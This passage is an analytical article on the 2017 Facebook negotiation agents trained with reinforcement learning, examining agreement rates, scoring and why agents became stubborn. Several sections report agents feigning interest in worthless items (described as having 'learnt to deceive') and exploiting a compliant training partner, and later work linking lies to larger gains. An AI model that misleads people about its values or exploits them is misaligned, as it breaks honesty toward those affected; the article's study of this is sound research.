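# How reinforcement learning makes negotiation agents stubborn and their language degenerate

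## The bargaining game and how agents are trained to play it

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains with a person or another program. Most early agents exchanged symbolic offers or chose sentences from a fixed stock. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained neural networks to bargain in free English, first by copying people and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Their paper, *Deal or No Deal?*, reported that agents trained this way won more points from a simulated opponent. However, people more often left these agents without a deal, and the training could pull the agents' language away from English.

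### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the game that Lewis and colleagues devised, two players see the same pile of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it. Each player has their own value for each type of item, which the other player never sees. The values are random, but the whole pile is always worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The players can therefore never both score 10.

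The players take turns writing free-form messages. Once one of them marks that they have a deal, the conversation stops and each player separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they receive; otherwise, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may also end the game without agreement, in which case both score zero. A negotiation can therefore fail because a player refuses to agree or because the players misunderstand who gets which items.

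Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator* reproduces one of the human games in full. The pile holds three books, one hat and two balls. For the first player, the hat is worth 8, each ball 1 and the books nothing. For the second, the hat is worth 3, each ball 2 and each book 1. The first player opens by claiming to love basketball and reading, although the balls and books are worth least to that player. The second asks for the hat and the balls. After some negotiation, the first player takes only the hat and the second gets the rest, for scores of 8 and 7. The combined score is 15 because the players value the items differently. The game rewards finding such trades as well as pushing for a larger share.

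Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these dialogues, covering 2,236 different scenarios, from workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words a turn. People reached agreement in 80.1% of them, and 76.9% of the deals were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could have done better without the other doing worse. The average score was 6.0. Lewis and colleagues do not specify whether that average counts failed negotiations as zero. If it does, the completed deals averaged about 7.5.

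Researchers have kept using the game since the networks of 2017. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used it to train GPT-3.5, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) and Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, took their scenarios from the original dataset. The rules and scoring differ between studies. Liao and colleagues let either player end the conversation at any time by submitting a private proposal, and the other must then submit one too. *Iterative Policy Optimization* divides the points by five, so a reward of 1 means half the value of the pile. Raw scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparison.

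### Haggling over one price

Conversation in the books-and-hats game consists mostly of bare demands. To get closer to real selling, He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built CraigslistBargain from 1,402 advertisements on the classified-ads site Craigslist for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. A buyer and a seller both see the advertisement and its listing price. The buyer also gets a private target price, set at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. They chat, and at any point either side can enter a formal offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Either side can also quit.

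The 6,682 human dialogues average 9.2 turns and are longer than those in Deal or No Deal, with about twice as many words per turn and a vocabulary about five times as large. He and colleagues encouraged the workers to embellish the goods and to bargain over extras such as delivery. In one dialogue, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer offers $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery if the buyer lives nearby, and they settle on $225 with delivery included.

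To train agents on this task, He and colleagues turned the final price into a score. A side scores 1 if it gets its own target (for the seller, the listing price) and 0 at the midpoint between the two targets. The midpoint for the television is $233.50, so $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. Each side scores −1 if they reach no deal, the same as if it had accepted the other's target. Whatever one side gains on the price the other loses, so they can't find trades like those the hat made possible.

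The buyer's target is a goal, not a limit, and the television buyer paid $33 more than the target. He et al. therefore had to choose limits for their models themselves. They set the buyer's maximum at the listing price and the seller's minimum at 70% of it.

### Imitation first

Training begins with the human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues turned each one into two examples, one from each player's side, with markers to separate what that player wrote from what that player read. They used these to train a small recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. The network learned to predict the next word from the conversation so far and six numbers, the count and private value of each type of item. A separate part of the network learned to predict the final split from the finished conversation.

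Training at this stage doesn't use points. The network learns to predict what a person typed, whether or not that person bargained well. The resulting imitation model writes fluent English within its narrow subject, but 76% of its messages in conversations with itself also appear word for word in the training data. It also gives in easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, a set of slides on the work, Lewis gives an example in which a partner says he will take everything and the model cheerfully agrees.

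### Then reinforcement

The next stage starts from the imitation model and lets it play for points. The learning agent bargains with a partner until the conversation ends, collects its score, and changes its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. Lewis and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Their equations combine into this update after a single conversation:

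$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{x_t \in X^A} \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1},\, g)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and X^A for the words in the dialogue that the learning agent wrote, not its partner's. The term p_θ(x_t | x_{0..t−1}, g) is the probability the network gave to the word x_t, given all the words before it and the agent's goals g, which are the item counts and values. Applying ∇_θ log to this probability gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that word more likely. The remaining terms determine how far the parameters move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The agent's score is r, and μ is the running average of its scores so far. The learning rate η scales the size of the steps. T is the length of the dialogue, and the discount factor γ, which Lewis and colleagues set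 at 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end.

Suppose the running average is 6. A deal worth 8 points gives r − μ = 2, and every word the agent wrote in that dialogue becomes more likely. A deal worth 3 points gives −3, and the agent's words become less likely. A failed negotiation scores 0, which gives −6. The update to a word twenty places before the end is about 36% as strong as the update to the last word. Apart from that discount, the update treats words that helped the agent win an item the same as the words around them.

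The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) matches the parts of this formula to the phrase that Williams's acronym stands for: the "nonnegative factor" is the learning rate, the "offset reinforcement" is the reward minus a baseline (here r − μ), and the "characteristic eligibility" is the gradient term. He et al. use the same update without the discount. Their paper prints the update with a minus sign, which must be a mistake, since it would make successful dialogues less likely.

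Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 simulated conversations in this way. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one imitation update on the human data to keep the language from drifting away from human usage.

Current work on language models mostly keeps the principle and changes the baseline. Wang and colleagues and *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) both use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model plays the same scenario several times and training compares each conversation's score with the others in its group. A penalty for drifting from the starting model serves roughly the same purpose as the inserted imitation updates. Liao and colleagues used a cruder method in which they had their model play 500 games against itself, kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate those, and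 repeated the round up to ten times.

### Who sits on the other side

The learning agent needs a partner for thousands of conversations, and people are slow and expensive. Lewis et al. therefore used the imitation model as a simulated partner and kept it fixed, updating only the agent after each conversation. They had tried updating both, but the pair diverged from human language. He et al. also kept the partner fixed.

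The term "self-play" doesn't specify whether the opponent is also learning. Facebook's *deal or no deal training ai bots to negotiate*, the company's announcement of the research, describes a model that practises against itself, but its opponent was a frozen copy. Liao and colleagues used the same model for both players, and each round of training changed both. Wang and colleagues trained two separate models, one for each player, with separate rewards. They sometimes paired a model with an older version of its opponent to keep training stable.

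A frozen partner keeps training steady because the same move keeps having the same effect, and if it learned from human text, it keeps answering in human English. But the agent can learn that one partner's habits as if they were the rules of bargaining. Wang and colleagues measure this as the agent's reward against its training partner minus its average reward against unfamiliar partners, and call the gap the static-counterpart mismatch. A partner that also learns has no fixed habits to exploit, but then nothing keeps either side's language close to the way people talk.

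### Keeping score

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of negotiations that end in a deal both sides record identically | Eight matching records in ten games: 80% |
| Agreed score | Average points over completed deals only | Eight deals at 7 points each, two failures: 7.0 |
| Overall score | Average points with failures counted as zero | The same ten games: 5.6 |
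| Pareto-optimal deal | A deal that neither side can improve on without making the other worse off | The hat for one player and all the rest for the other, in the game above |
| Perplexity | How badly a model predicts human text; lower is closer to human language | 5.47 for the 2017 imitation model, about the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely words |
| Reservation value | The worst outcome a negotiator should accept, given what it gets without a deal | A seller with a firm offer of $200 elsewhere should refuse $190 |

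The two scores can move in opposite directions. An agent that holds out for 8 points and reaches a deal in six games out of ten has a higher agreed score than the one in the table (8.0 against 7.0) but a lower overall score (4.8 against 5.6). For this reason, Tabacof and Joglekar include failed negotiations in their main average, scoring each one −0.3 on a scale where the best possible contract is worth 1.

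Since the players can't both get 10 points, a good result for a pair of agents is well below that. In Liao and colleagues' version, two copies of one model can average at most 7.5 points each, and the average over all Pareto-optimal outcomes is 6.6. Pareto-optimality doesn't measure fairness, since giving one player the entire pile is Pareto-optimal whenever that player values every item in it. When players negotiate only over price, every price is Pareto-optimal, so the measure is useful only when there are several goods to trade.

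In Deal or No Deal, each player's reservation value is zero, the score for failing to agree, so a player who cares only about points should prefer a one-point deal to no deal. Tabacof and Joglekar's seller is in an even weaker position, because its penalty for failing to agree is worse than its worst possible contract. Outside these games, a car dealer with another customer waiting may reasonably turn down a small gain, as may a person who would rather have nothing than give in to a bully.

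Perplexity also needs careful interpretation. It rises when a model's English gets worse, but Lewis and colleagues point out that it may also rise because the model has different things to say. An agent that rejects offers most people would accept will look less human by this measure even if its grammar is perfect.

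## What the 2017 agents did to their human partners

Lewis and colleagues compared four agents on scenarios kept out of training. One was the imitation model, and another was the same network after reinforcement learning. The other two used dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, they drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The rollout agent did this with the imitation model, and the combined agent did it with the reinforced network.

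Each agent bargained with the imitation model and with workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers told the workers they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to realise they weren't. The workers were therefore reacting to what they thought was a stubborn person. People who know they face a program might behave differently.

In the table, the agent's average score comes first and its partner's second.

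| Agent | Partner | Overall score | Agreed score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation model | 5.4 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 87.9% |
| Reinforced | Imitation model | 7.1 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 4.7 | 89.9% |
| Rollout | Imitation model | 7.3 / 5.1 | 7.9 / 5.5 | 92.9% |
| Combined | Imitation model | 8.3 / 4.2 | 8.8 / 4.5 | 94.4% |
| Imitation | People | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforced | People | 4.3 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 7.5 | 67.3% |
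| Rollout | People | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Combined | People | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% |

Against the imitation model, the combined agent's harder bargaining had no apparent downside. It scored almost 3 points more than the imitation model did and closed more deals. With people, however, it reached agreement in only 57.2% of its conversations, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model and 80.1% for two people bargaining with each other.

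The human partners scored lower with the combined agent mainly because more negotiations failed. Their overall average fell from 5.8 points with the imitation model to 4.2 with the combined agent, but those who reached a deal still averaged 7.1, down from 7.6. If the combined agent had closed deals on those terms as often as the imitation model did, its partners would have averaged about 5.4 overall. Worse terms therefore account for roughly 0.4 of the 1.6 points they lost, and failed negotiations account for the rest. The 0.4 figure probably understates how hard the agent pushed, because the average for completed deals leaves out people who rejected its worst offers.

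### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Lewis and colleagues claim to be the first to show that end-to-end dialogue agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform imitation-trained ones in negotiations with people. Their reinforced agent did score higher in completed deals, averaging 6.4 points against the imitation model's 6.2. But the game scores failed negotiations as zero, and with those included the reinforced agent did worse, averaging 4.3 against 4.7.

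Reinforcement learning also lowered the overall score of the agents that used rollouts, from 5.2 to 4.6. The best overall score against people therefore came from the agent that used rollouts and was trained only by imitation.

The claim does hold on another measure, the agent's overall score minus the human's, which Lewis plots in his slides. The difference is −1.1 for the imitation model, −0.7 for the reinforced agent, −0.2 for the rollout agent and +0.4 for the combined agent, so reinforcement learning helps both with and without rollouts. But the reinforced agent earned 0.4 points less than the imitation model, and narrowed the gap only because its partners earned 0.8 less. That would be progress if the goal were to beat the other player, but training rewarded the agents only for their own points.

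Facebook announced that its best agent, which used both methods, "matched" human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. The agent did finish slightly ahead of the people it met, but it earned less than people typically earn from each other. People averaged 6.0 in the recorded dialogues. Even if that figure covers only completed deals, their average with failures included is about 4.8, compared with the agent's 4.6.

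Lewis and colleagues don't report how many conversations each agent had with people, or any confidence intervals, so it is unclear how reliable these differences are. If each agent had 100 conversations, the drop in agreement from 76.5% to 67.3% would be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. The drop to 57.2% would be about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The overall scores of the imitation model and the combined agent, 4.7 and 4.6, are too close to rank.

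### Who walked away

Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals largely to the agents' aggressive tactics, which they say led people to leave. Walking away earned people nothing, but they often "preferred this course over capitulating to an uncompromising opponent". Facebook also said in its announcement that people sometimes walk away, whereas the model keeps negotiating until it succeeds. The agents had a reservation value of zero, so they had no reason to leave.

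The agreement rate alone can't confirm this account, because it counts mismatched records as failures along with walkaways. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), a later experiment with other negotiation agents, found that the person and the agent entered different deals in nearly 30% of cases, mostly because one of them had made an error. The researchers worked out what the two sides had agreed and corrected the records. Under the 2017 rules, both players would have scored zero in these cases.

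Some of the 2017 failures were therefore probably mistakes. Walkaways are still more likely to be the main cause of the fall in agreement, because mistakes could explain it only if the combined agent caused many more of them than the imitation model did. The combined agent may have caused some, because it sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. But it agreed with its simulated partner more often than any other agent did, which doesn't suggest that it had general difficulty recording deals.

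Conversations with people also grew longer, from 5.3 turns on average with the imitation model to 7.2 with the combined agent. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent accepted deals less quickly. Failed negotiations may account for part of the increase, since the rules let players give up only after ten turns.

A worker who refused a bad offer may have given up very little. If Lewis and colleagues paid for the test as they had for the training dialogues, with a bonus only for a maximal score, a worker would have earned the same from a 3-point deal as from no deal. People with more at stake might have given in more often, so the 57.2% may not carry over to a real sale.

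People also threatened each other with no deal. In a dialogue on Lewis's slides, one player calls an offer unfair and demands an even split or nothing, and the other replies "Fine walk away with nothing". After another barbed exchange, one of them gives in and settles for a hat and a book, so they reach a deal despite the threat and part cheerfully.

### The same demand again

The combined agent often didn't change its demands. In another dialogue on Lewis's slides, under a heading describing the models' bargaining as "(too) aggressive", the agent says "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person offers the hat and the book, then asks for at least two balls and the book, then asks whether the partner is reading the messages, and the last reply is "No deal".

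Lewis and colleagues found that the agents that were trained to score points, or that searched for ways to score them, tended to repeat the same demand each turn, usually in slightly different words. This tactic worked better on the compliant imitation model than on people.

The 2017 paper's example of stubbornness still ends well for both sides. The agent and a person are dividing a book, a hat and three balls. The combined agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing. The person values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent asks for the book and the hat and offers the balls in return. The person refuses and proposes to take the book and leave the rest. The agent replies "Ok", but then claims the book and the hat again. The person accepts after checking that they would get all the balls.

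The agent scores 10 and the person 6. The person's proposal would have given the agent 4 points and the person 3. By repeating its demand, the agent got them both a much better trade, although nothing in the dialogue shows that it had worked out what the balls were worth to the person.

Training gave the combined agent a strong tendency to hold out, but it still compromised in some conversations. In a third dialogue, over three books, three hats and a ball, both players begin by claiming all the books and hats, which are worth 9 points to each. The agent's next offer would leave it with 8 points. It finally accepts the hats and the ball, worth 7, and the person takes the books, worth 6.

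### The worthless books

The tactic that drew most attention was showing interest in an item worth nothing to the agent, then later giving it up as a compromise. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this and conclude that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

In the example dialogue, the combined agent and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and the ball are worth nothing. To the person, each book is worth 1, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The agent opens by offering the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses, saying that the ball won't give them anything. The agent then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest. The person accepts, which gives the agent 10 points and the person 6.

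The researchers had reason to call this deceit. Players can infer each other's values only from the conversation, and as Facebook's announcement explains, the natural inference is that a player who asks for the ball values it highly. By asking for the books, the agent gave the person reason to think it valued them, so giving them up looked like a sacrifice even though the agent was losing nothing. The person could also have lost points by being misled. Someone who knew that the agent valued only the hats might have held out for one, leaving the agent with 5 points and the person with 8.

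But the same messages also fit an ordinary high opening demand. The agent never states that the books are worth anything to it. It asks for nearly the whole pile and, when the person refuses, falls back on the items that score. A program that had only this tactic would produce the same conversation. The agent's second message is accurate, since the hats are all it needs. Read literally, the only false statement about value is the person's, since the ball is worth 2 points to them. The person also has a reason to accept without being fooled, because the new offer is worth 6 points and the old one was worth 2.

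Lewis's slides give a similar example under the more cautious heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". Two of the three item types are worth nothing to the model. One player says it would need the book and three hats, and the other says it would like the ball and two hats, then settles for the ball and one hat. "I would like" is closer to a claim about preferences than the demand for the books was, but it is also a standard way to make an offer in this game.

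Part of the dispute is about what a deceiver must have in mind. Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about the other side's beliefs, but their method doesn't require the agent to form any. Reinforcement learning makes the words that precede high scores more likely, and a rollout predicts what the partner will write next without separately estimating what the partner believes. Alex Rudnicky of Carnegie Mellon University similarly said in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* that such a system can work through complex human behaviour without truly understanding it.

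Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent, according to Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. Some exclude inadvertent cases, while others count causing or maintaining a false belief as deception even if the speaker doesn't believe it is false. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals.

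This definition doesn't depend on what the agent has in mind, but it still requires false beliefs and a regular pattern of behaviour that produces them. The printed dialogue doesn't show what the person believed about the books. Abdulhai and colleagues measure this directly in conversations between language models, by comparing the listener's estimated beliefs with the facts after each message. Lewis and colleagues report no such measurement for their human partners. They also don't say how often each agent asked for worthless items, so readers can't tell whether the agents trained for points did so more than the imitation model. If they did, and if those openings earned more than a plain request for the valuable items, the case for a learned deceptive tactic would be much stronger. The published dialogues show only that the agent made high demands and gave up items of little or no value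 to it.

The tactic's origin is also unclear. Facebook's announcement says the bot discovered it, but also that people use it regularly. The paper, however, describes the people in the training data as "generally honest". Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie*, quoting a Quartz report, says Facebook wasn't sure whether the system had learned the tactic from people or stumbled on it. At least one person in the data, the player who claimed to love basketball and reading, had used a bolder version. Rollouts can only choose among messages the network already drafts, so the combined agent's network must have been producing openings like the one about the books before the search selected them.

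More recent work suggests that misleading the other side may help a little. In *PieArena* (2026), which tests language models in negotiations, telling one more lie per message than the counterpart was associated with a share of the gains about 3 percentage points larger. This correlation covers only negotiations that ended in a mutually beneficial deal, so it leaves out any deals that lying may have prevented. Conceding low-value items is different from lying about them, and designers now openly ask agents to do it. Wang and colleagues prompted their agents in the same game to "concede low-value items strategically".

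## Telling hard bargaining from good bargaining

A negotiator who keeps repeating a demand may be bargaining well if the demand describes the best deal for both sides, or if the negotiator has a better offer elsewhere. To judge the 2017 agents, we need a definition of hard bargaining that doesn't depend on how the conversation ended.

Hard bargaining means holding to a high demand and conceding little or nothing, whatever the partner says. Researchers who study human negotiators define it in much the same way. *The price is right*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hard line as an extreme opening proposal followed by few and small concessions, with hardly any early on. Soft-line negotiators open moderately and concede more, especially at the start.

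Hard bargaining isn't defined by tone. The combined agent, for example, closed one of its 10-point deals with "Great! Thank you!" A high opening demand isn't enough to count as hard bargaining, because a negotiator may open high and then make concessions after learning what the other side wants.

### Refusal and spite

Refusing a deal below one's reservation value is good bargaining, however stubborn it looks. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) had people negotiate the sale of a factory. The buyer could build a new one for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million. The buyer is therefore right to refuse to pay €31 million, but loses €10 million by turning down a final price of €20 million and then having to build.

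Any price between €12 million and €30 million leaves both sides better off than no deal. Negotiation researchers call this range the bargaining zone. However, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, argue that a bargaining zone doesn't guarantee that both sides want an agreement. They call a breakdown "forced" if one side sees a benefit in it and "unwanted" if neither does. In the books-and-hats game, two players who record different deals by mistake have an unwanted breakdown. A person who would rather have nothing than give in to a stubborn partner has forced one, even though both players score zero.

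A spiteful negotiator will accept a loss to leave the other side with less, whereas a hard bargainer wants more for itself. The 2017 agents' reward counted only their own points, so training gave them no reason to harm a partner unless doing so earned them more. The people who walked out are harder to classify, because someone who gives up 3 points so that the agent doesn't get 7 may be acting out of spite or objecting to an unfair split, and the scores are the same in both cases.

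### One book, one hat and three balls

The 2017 negotiation over a book, a hat and three balls shows how hard bargaining can coincide with efficient bargaining, which means finding deals that waste as little value as possible. The book, the hat and each ball were worth 6, 4 and 0 points to the combined agent, and 3, 1 and 2 to the person. There are 16 ways to divide these five items, and four of them are Pareto-optimal:

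| Agent takes | Person takes | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hat | Three balls | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Book | Hat and three balls | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Hat | Book and three balls | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent held out for the first of these deals and got it. This deal has the highest joint value, although it looks greedy because it is the agent's best possible result and the worst of the four for the person. Under a well-known rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the best deal is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. This deal is also the best by that rule, with a product of 60 against 42 for the next best. A mediator who knew both players' values could reasonably have recommended it.

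Accepting the person's counter-proposal would have been more agreeable but worse for both. The agent's conduct also wasn't spiteful. It offered the person all three balls in its first message, although keeping one would have lowered the person's score by 2 points without lowering the agent's.

The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the agent worked out that the person wanted the balls and cared little about the hat. A greedy agent could have reached the same deal knowing only its own values.

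Changing the person's values would help to separate hard bargaining from good bargaining. Suppose the person values the book at 7, the hat at nothing and each ball at 1, which the rules of the game allow. The agent's private information stays the same. Taking the book and the hat still earns the agent 10 points but now leaves the person with only 3. If the agent takes just the hat, it gets 4 and the person gets 10, for a joint value of 14 instead of 13. An agent that responds to its partner should notice the person's insistence on the book and expect more resistance. A hard bargainer would make the same demand as before. Lewis and colleagues report no paired test of this kind.

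The Pareto measure can't distinguish the two kinds of agent, because taking the book and the hat is also Pareto-optimal in the altered game. Any deal that gives an agent every item it values, and its partner the rest, is Pareto-optimal, because the partner could gain only by taking something the agent values. An agent could therefore ignore its partner and demand exactly the items it values, and every deal people accepted would be Pareto-optimal.

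This makes the combined agent's record less impressive than it looks. Of its completed deals with people, 82.4% were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2% for the imitation model. Some of that increase may come from better trades, and some from the agent getting more of what it wanted. Joint value is a better check, since an agent lowers it by insisting on items that its partner values more. The two sides together averaged 15.1 points in the combined agent's completed deals, against 13.8 in the imitation model's, but both measures leave out the people who refused.

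### Counting the deals that failed

If people tend to refuse an agent's worst offers, the deals that remain are the ones in which its demands happened to suit the partner, and this distorts the averages. Suppose a hard bargainer demands the book and the hat in both versions of the book-and-hat game, and the person accepts when the balls are worth 6 points but refuses when they are worth 3. Its one completed deal gives it an agreed score of 10 and a joint value of 16. A more flexible agent makes the same deal in the first game and settles for the hat in the second, so its agreed score averages only 7 and its joint value averages 15.

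The flexible agent looks worse on both measures and ties with the hard bargainer on Pareto-optimality. But if the failure counts as zero, the flexible agent averages 7 points and its partners 8, while the hard bargainer averages 5 and its partners 3.

When a failed negotiation scores zero, an agent's overall score is its agreement rate multiplied by its average score in the deals it reaches. The combined agent averaged 8 points a deal, so it needed to reach agreement with people about 59% of the time to match the imitation model's overall score, and its agreement rate was just below that.

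The same correction works for Pareto-optimality. Lewis and colleagues report the share of completed deals that were Pareto-optimal. The last column of this table shows that share multiplied by the agreement rate, which gives the share of all negotiations that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. Their paper does not report this figure.

| Agent, bargaining with people | Agreement rate | Pareto-optimal share of deals | Pareto-optimal share of all negotiations (calculated) |
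|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% |
| Reinforced | 67.3% | 69.1% | 47% |
| Rollout | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% |
| Combined | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% |

When failed negotiations are counted, the combined agent drops from first place in the share of Pareto-optimal deals to roughly level with the reinforced agent at the bottom. The rollout agent, whose network learned only by imitation, ranks first among the agents. Two people bargaining with each other reached a Pareto-optimal deal in about 62% of their negotiations. Joint value changes in the same way, with the combined agent and its human partners earning 8.8 points between them, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model and its partners.

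The correction barely changes the ranking against the simulated partner. The combined agent reached a Pareto-optimal deal in about 71% of those negotiations, and the imitation model in about 44%. A developer who tested only against the simulated partner would have seen an agent tougher and more efficient than the imitation model.

The overall score also treats failing to agree as worth nothing. If each agent could have fallen back on an outside offer worth 3 points, the same agreement rates and scores on agreed deals would have given the combined agent an average of 5.9 and the imitation model 5.4. An agent loses less by holding out when its alternative is good, so a fair test has to score failures at what they would be worth to the negotiator.

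### When toughness pays between people

Hard bargaining often gets people a better deal. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of distributive negotiations, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hard-line strategies led to better economic results, and soft-line strategies led to better social and emotional ones, such as goodwill.

Toughness helped most when the negotiators could see each other, the opposing party was male, the negotiators were told to maximise their own outcomes, and they knew the bargaining zone. The 2017 agents reliably met only the condition about maximising their own outcomes, because they were trained to maximise their own points. They bargained by text and couldn't see their partners' values. Soft-line negotiators did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, which requires the attention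 to a partner that hard bargaining lacks.

Hüffmeier and colleagues had also expected a soft line to work better where a breakdown was likely and damaging, but it didn't. That result counts against any simple rule that agents should soften whenever failure would be damaging. However, researchers in this field have often left failed negotiations out of their data. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) collected 374 measured effects from 90 studies, of which 320 concerned the value of agreements and only 13 concerned breakdowns. They warn that leaving out failed negotiations can exaggerate the benefits of a bold opening.

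In their analysis, ambitious first offers improved the value of the agreement by 1.14 standard deviations compared with moderate ones, a large effect. They also led to more breakdowns and left the other side less satisfied, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gain in value may be overstated, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Two methods of correcting for this bias reduced the gain to 0.56 and 0.32, though others indicated that no correction was needed. The results for breakdowns and satisfaction showed almost no sign of the same bias.

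Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million, and received one of four opening offers ranging from $21 million to $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers but made the buyers expect the talks to break down. Some of this pessimism was justified, since three of the four openings exceeded the buyers' limit. But anger accounted for 42% of the explained variation in expected agreement, and thoughts about the buyer's own finances for less than 1%.

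The second experiment, with 1,069 people, involved several issues and room for trades, so it was closer to the books-and-hats game. A bold opening raised the buyers' counteroffers by less than in the plant sale, but the increase in expected breakdowns wasn't detectably smaller. Toughness is therefore less worthwhile when there are several goods to divide, although the buyers in these experiments faced a scripted seller.

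A tough manner can help even without a tougher demand. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* held first offers constant and found that firm wording earned better economic results than friendly wording. In its laboratory test, friendly buyers paid 15% more for an antique sugar bowl, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, found across 64 studies that showing negative emotion generally wins concessions but reduces trust. An agent's tone therefore may not show how much it is conceding.

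The clearest evidence on refusing to concede comes from the factory sale. Mertes and colleagues had all 173 participants play the buyer. The experimenter posed as another participant and played the seller, following a script over six rounds. The seller matched some buyers' concessions in full, and 14.0% of those negotiations failed. Other buyers got back only a quarter of what they conceded, and 68.2% of those negotiations failed, even though every buyer had an offer better than building a new factory by the second round at the latest.

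The hard seller almost certainly gained less on average than the seller that matched concessions. The opening offers were €11 million and €31 million, so two sides that match each other's concessions meet at €21 million, which is €9 million more than the seller's other offer. The matching seller reached agreement 86% of the time, so its average gain would be about €7.7 million. The hard seller reached agreement 31.8% of the time, so even if every sale had been at the buyer's limit of €30 million, its average gain would have been only €5.7 million.

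The participants received €15 whatever happened, so they lost no money by walking out, and real buyers might have been more patient. But negotiations often fail outside the laboratory too. AMBA & BGA's *How To Overcome Negotiation Impasses*, an article for business schools, cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended without a deal. In many of those negotiations, there may have been no price that suited both sides, so the figure isn't a baseline for the 2017 game, where a worthwhile deal always existed.

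Buyers who faced the hard seller grew angrier and increasingly doubted that the seller wanted a deal. When the seller was hard for three rounds and then matched the buyer's concessions for three, both reactions faded and 32.6% of the negotiations failed, less than half the rate under constant hardness. The reverse order produced almost the same failure rate, 30.2%. The seller's total concessions seem to have mattered more than their timing, though with 43 buyers in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two orders.

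## Why an agreeable training partner teaches stubbornness

The simulated partner in the 2017 training behaved differently from the people who later walked out on the agents. *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, which repeated that training in 2023, blames the agents' stubbornness on this difference. The argument has five steps:

1. Most recorded negotiations end in agreement.
2. A model that imitates them gives in if its partner keeps insisting.
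3. The learning agent's reward counts only its own points.
4. Insisting is therefore the best reply to that model, and training finds it.
5. People are less compliant than the model, and many of them leave.

The weakest link is between the first two steps, because people who usually reach agreement don't necessarily agree to anything.

### How imitation produces a pushover

About 80% of the recorded negotiations ended in a deal, and some of the others failed because the two sides' records didn't match. The imitation model's training data therefore contained few examples of people walking away and little information about why they do.

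That explains why the model rarely leaves, but not why it accepts terrible terms. The people in the recordings mostly agreed to deals that were good for them, and a model that copied them perfectly would turn down bad deals as often as they did.

Lewis and colleagues supply part of the explanation. Their model often gives a higher probability to accepting an offer than to making a counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to agree than to propose something else. They also generated text with a setting that favours likely words even more strongly, in effect squaring each word's probability and rescaling the results to add up to one.

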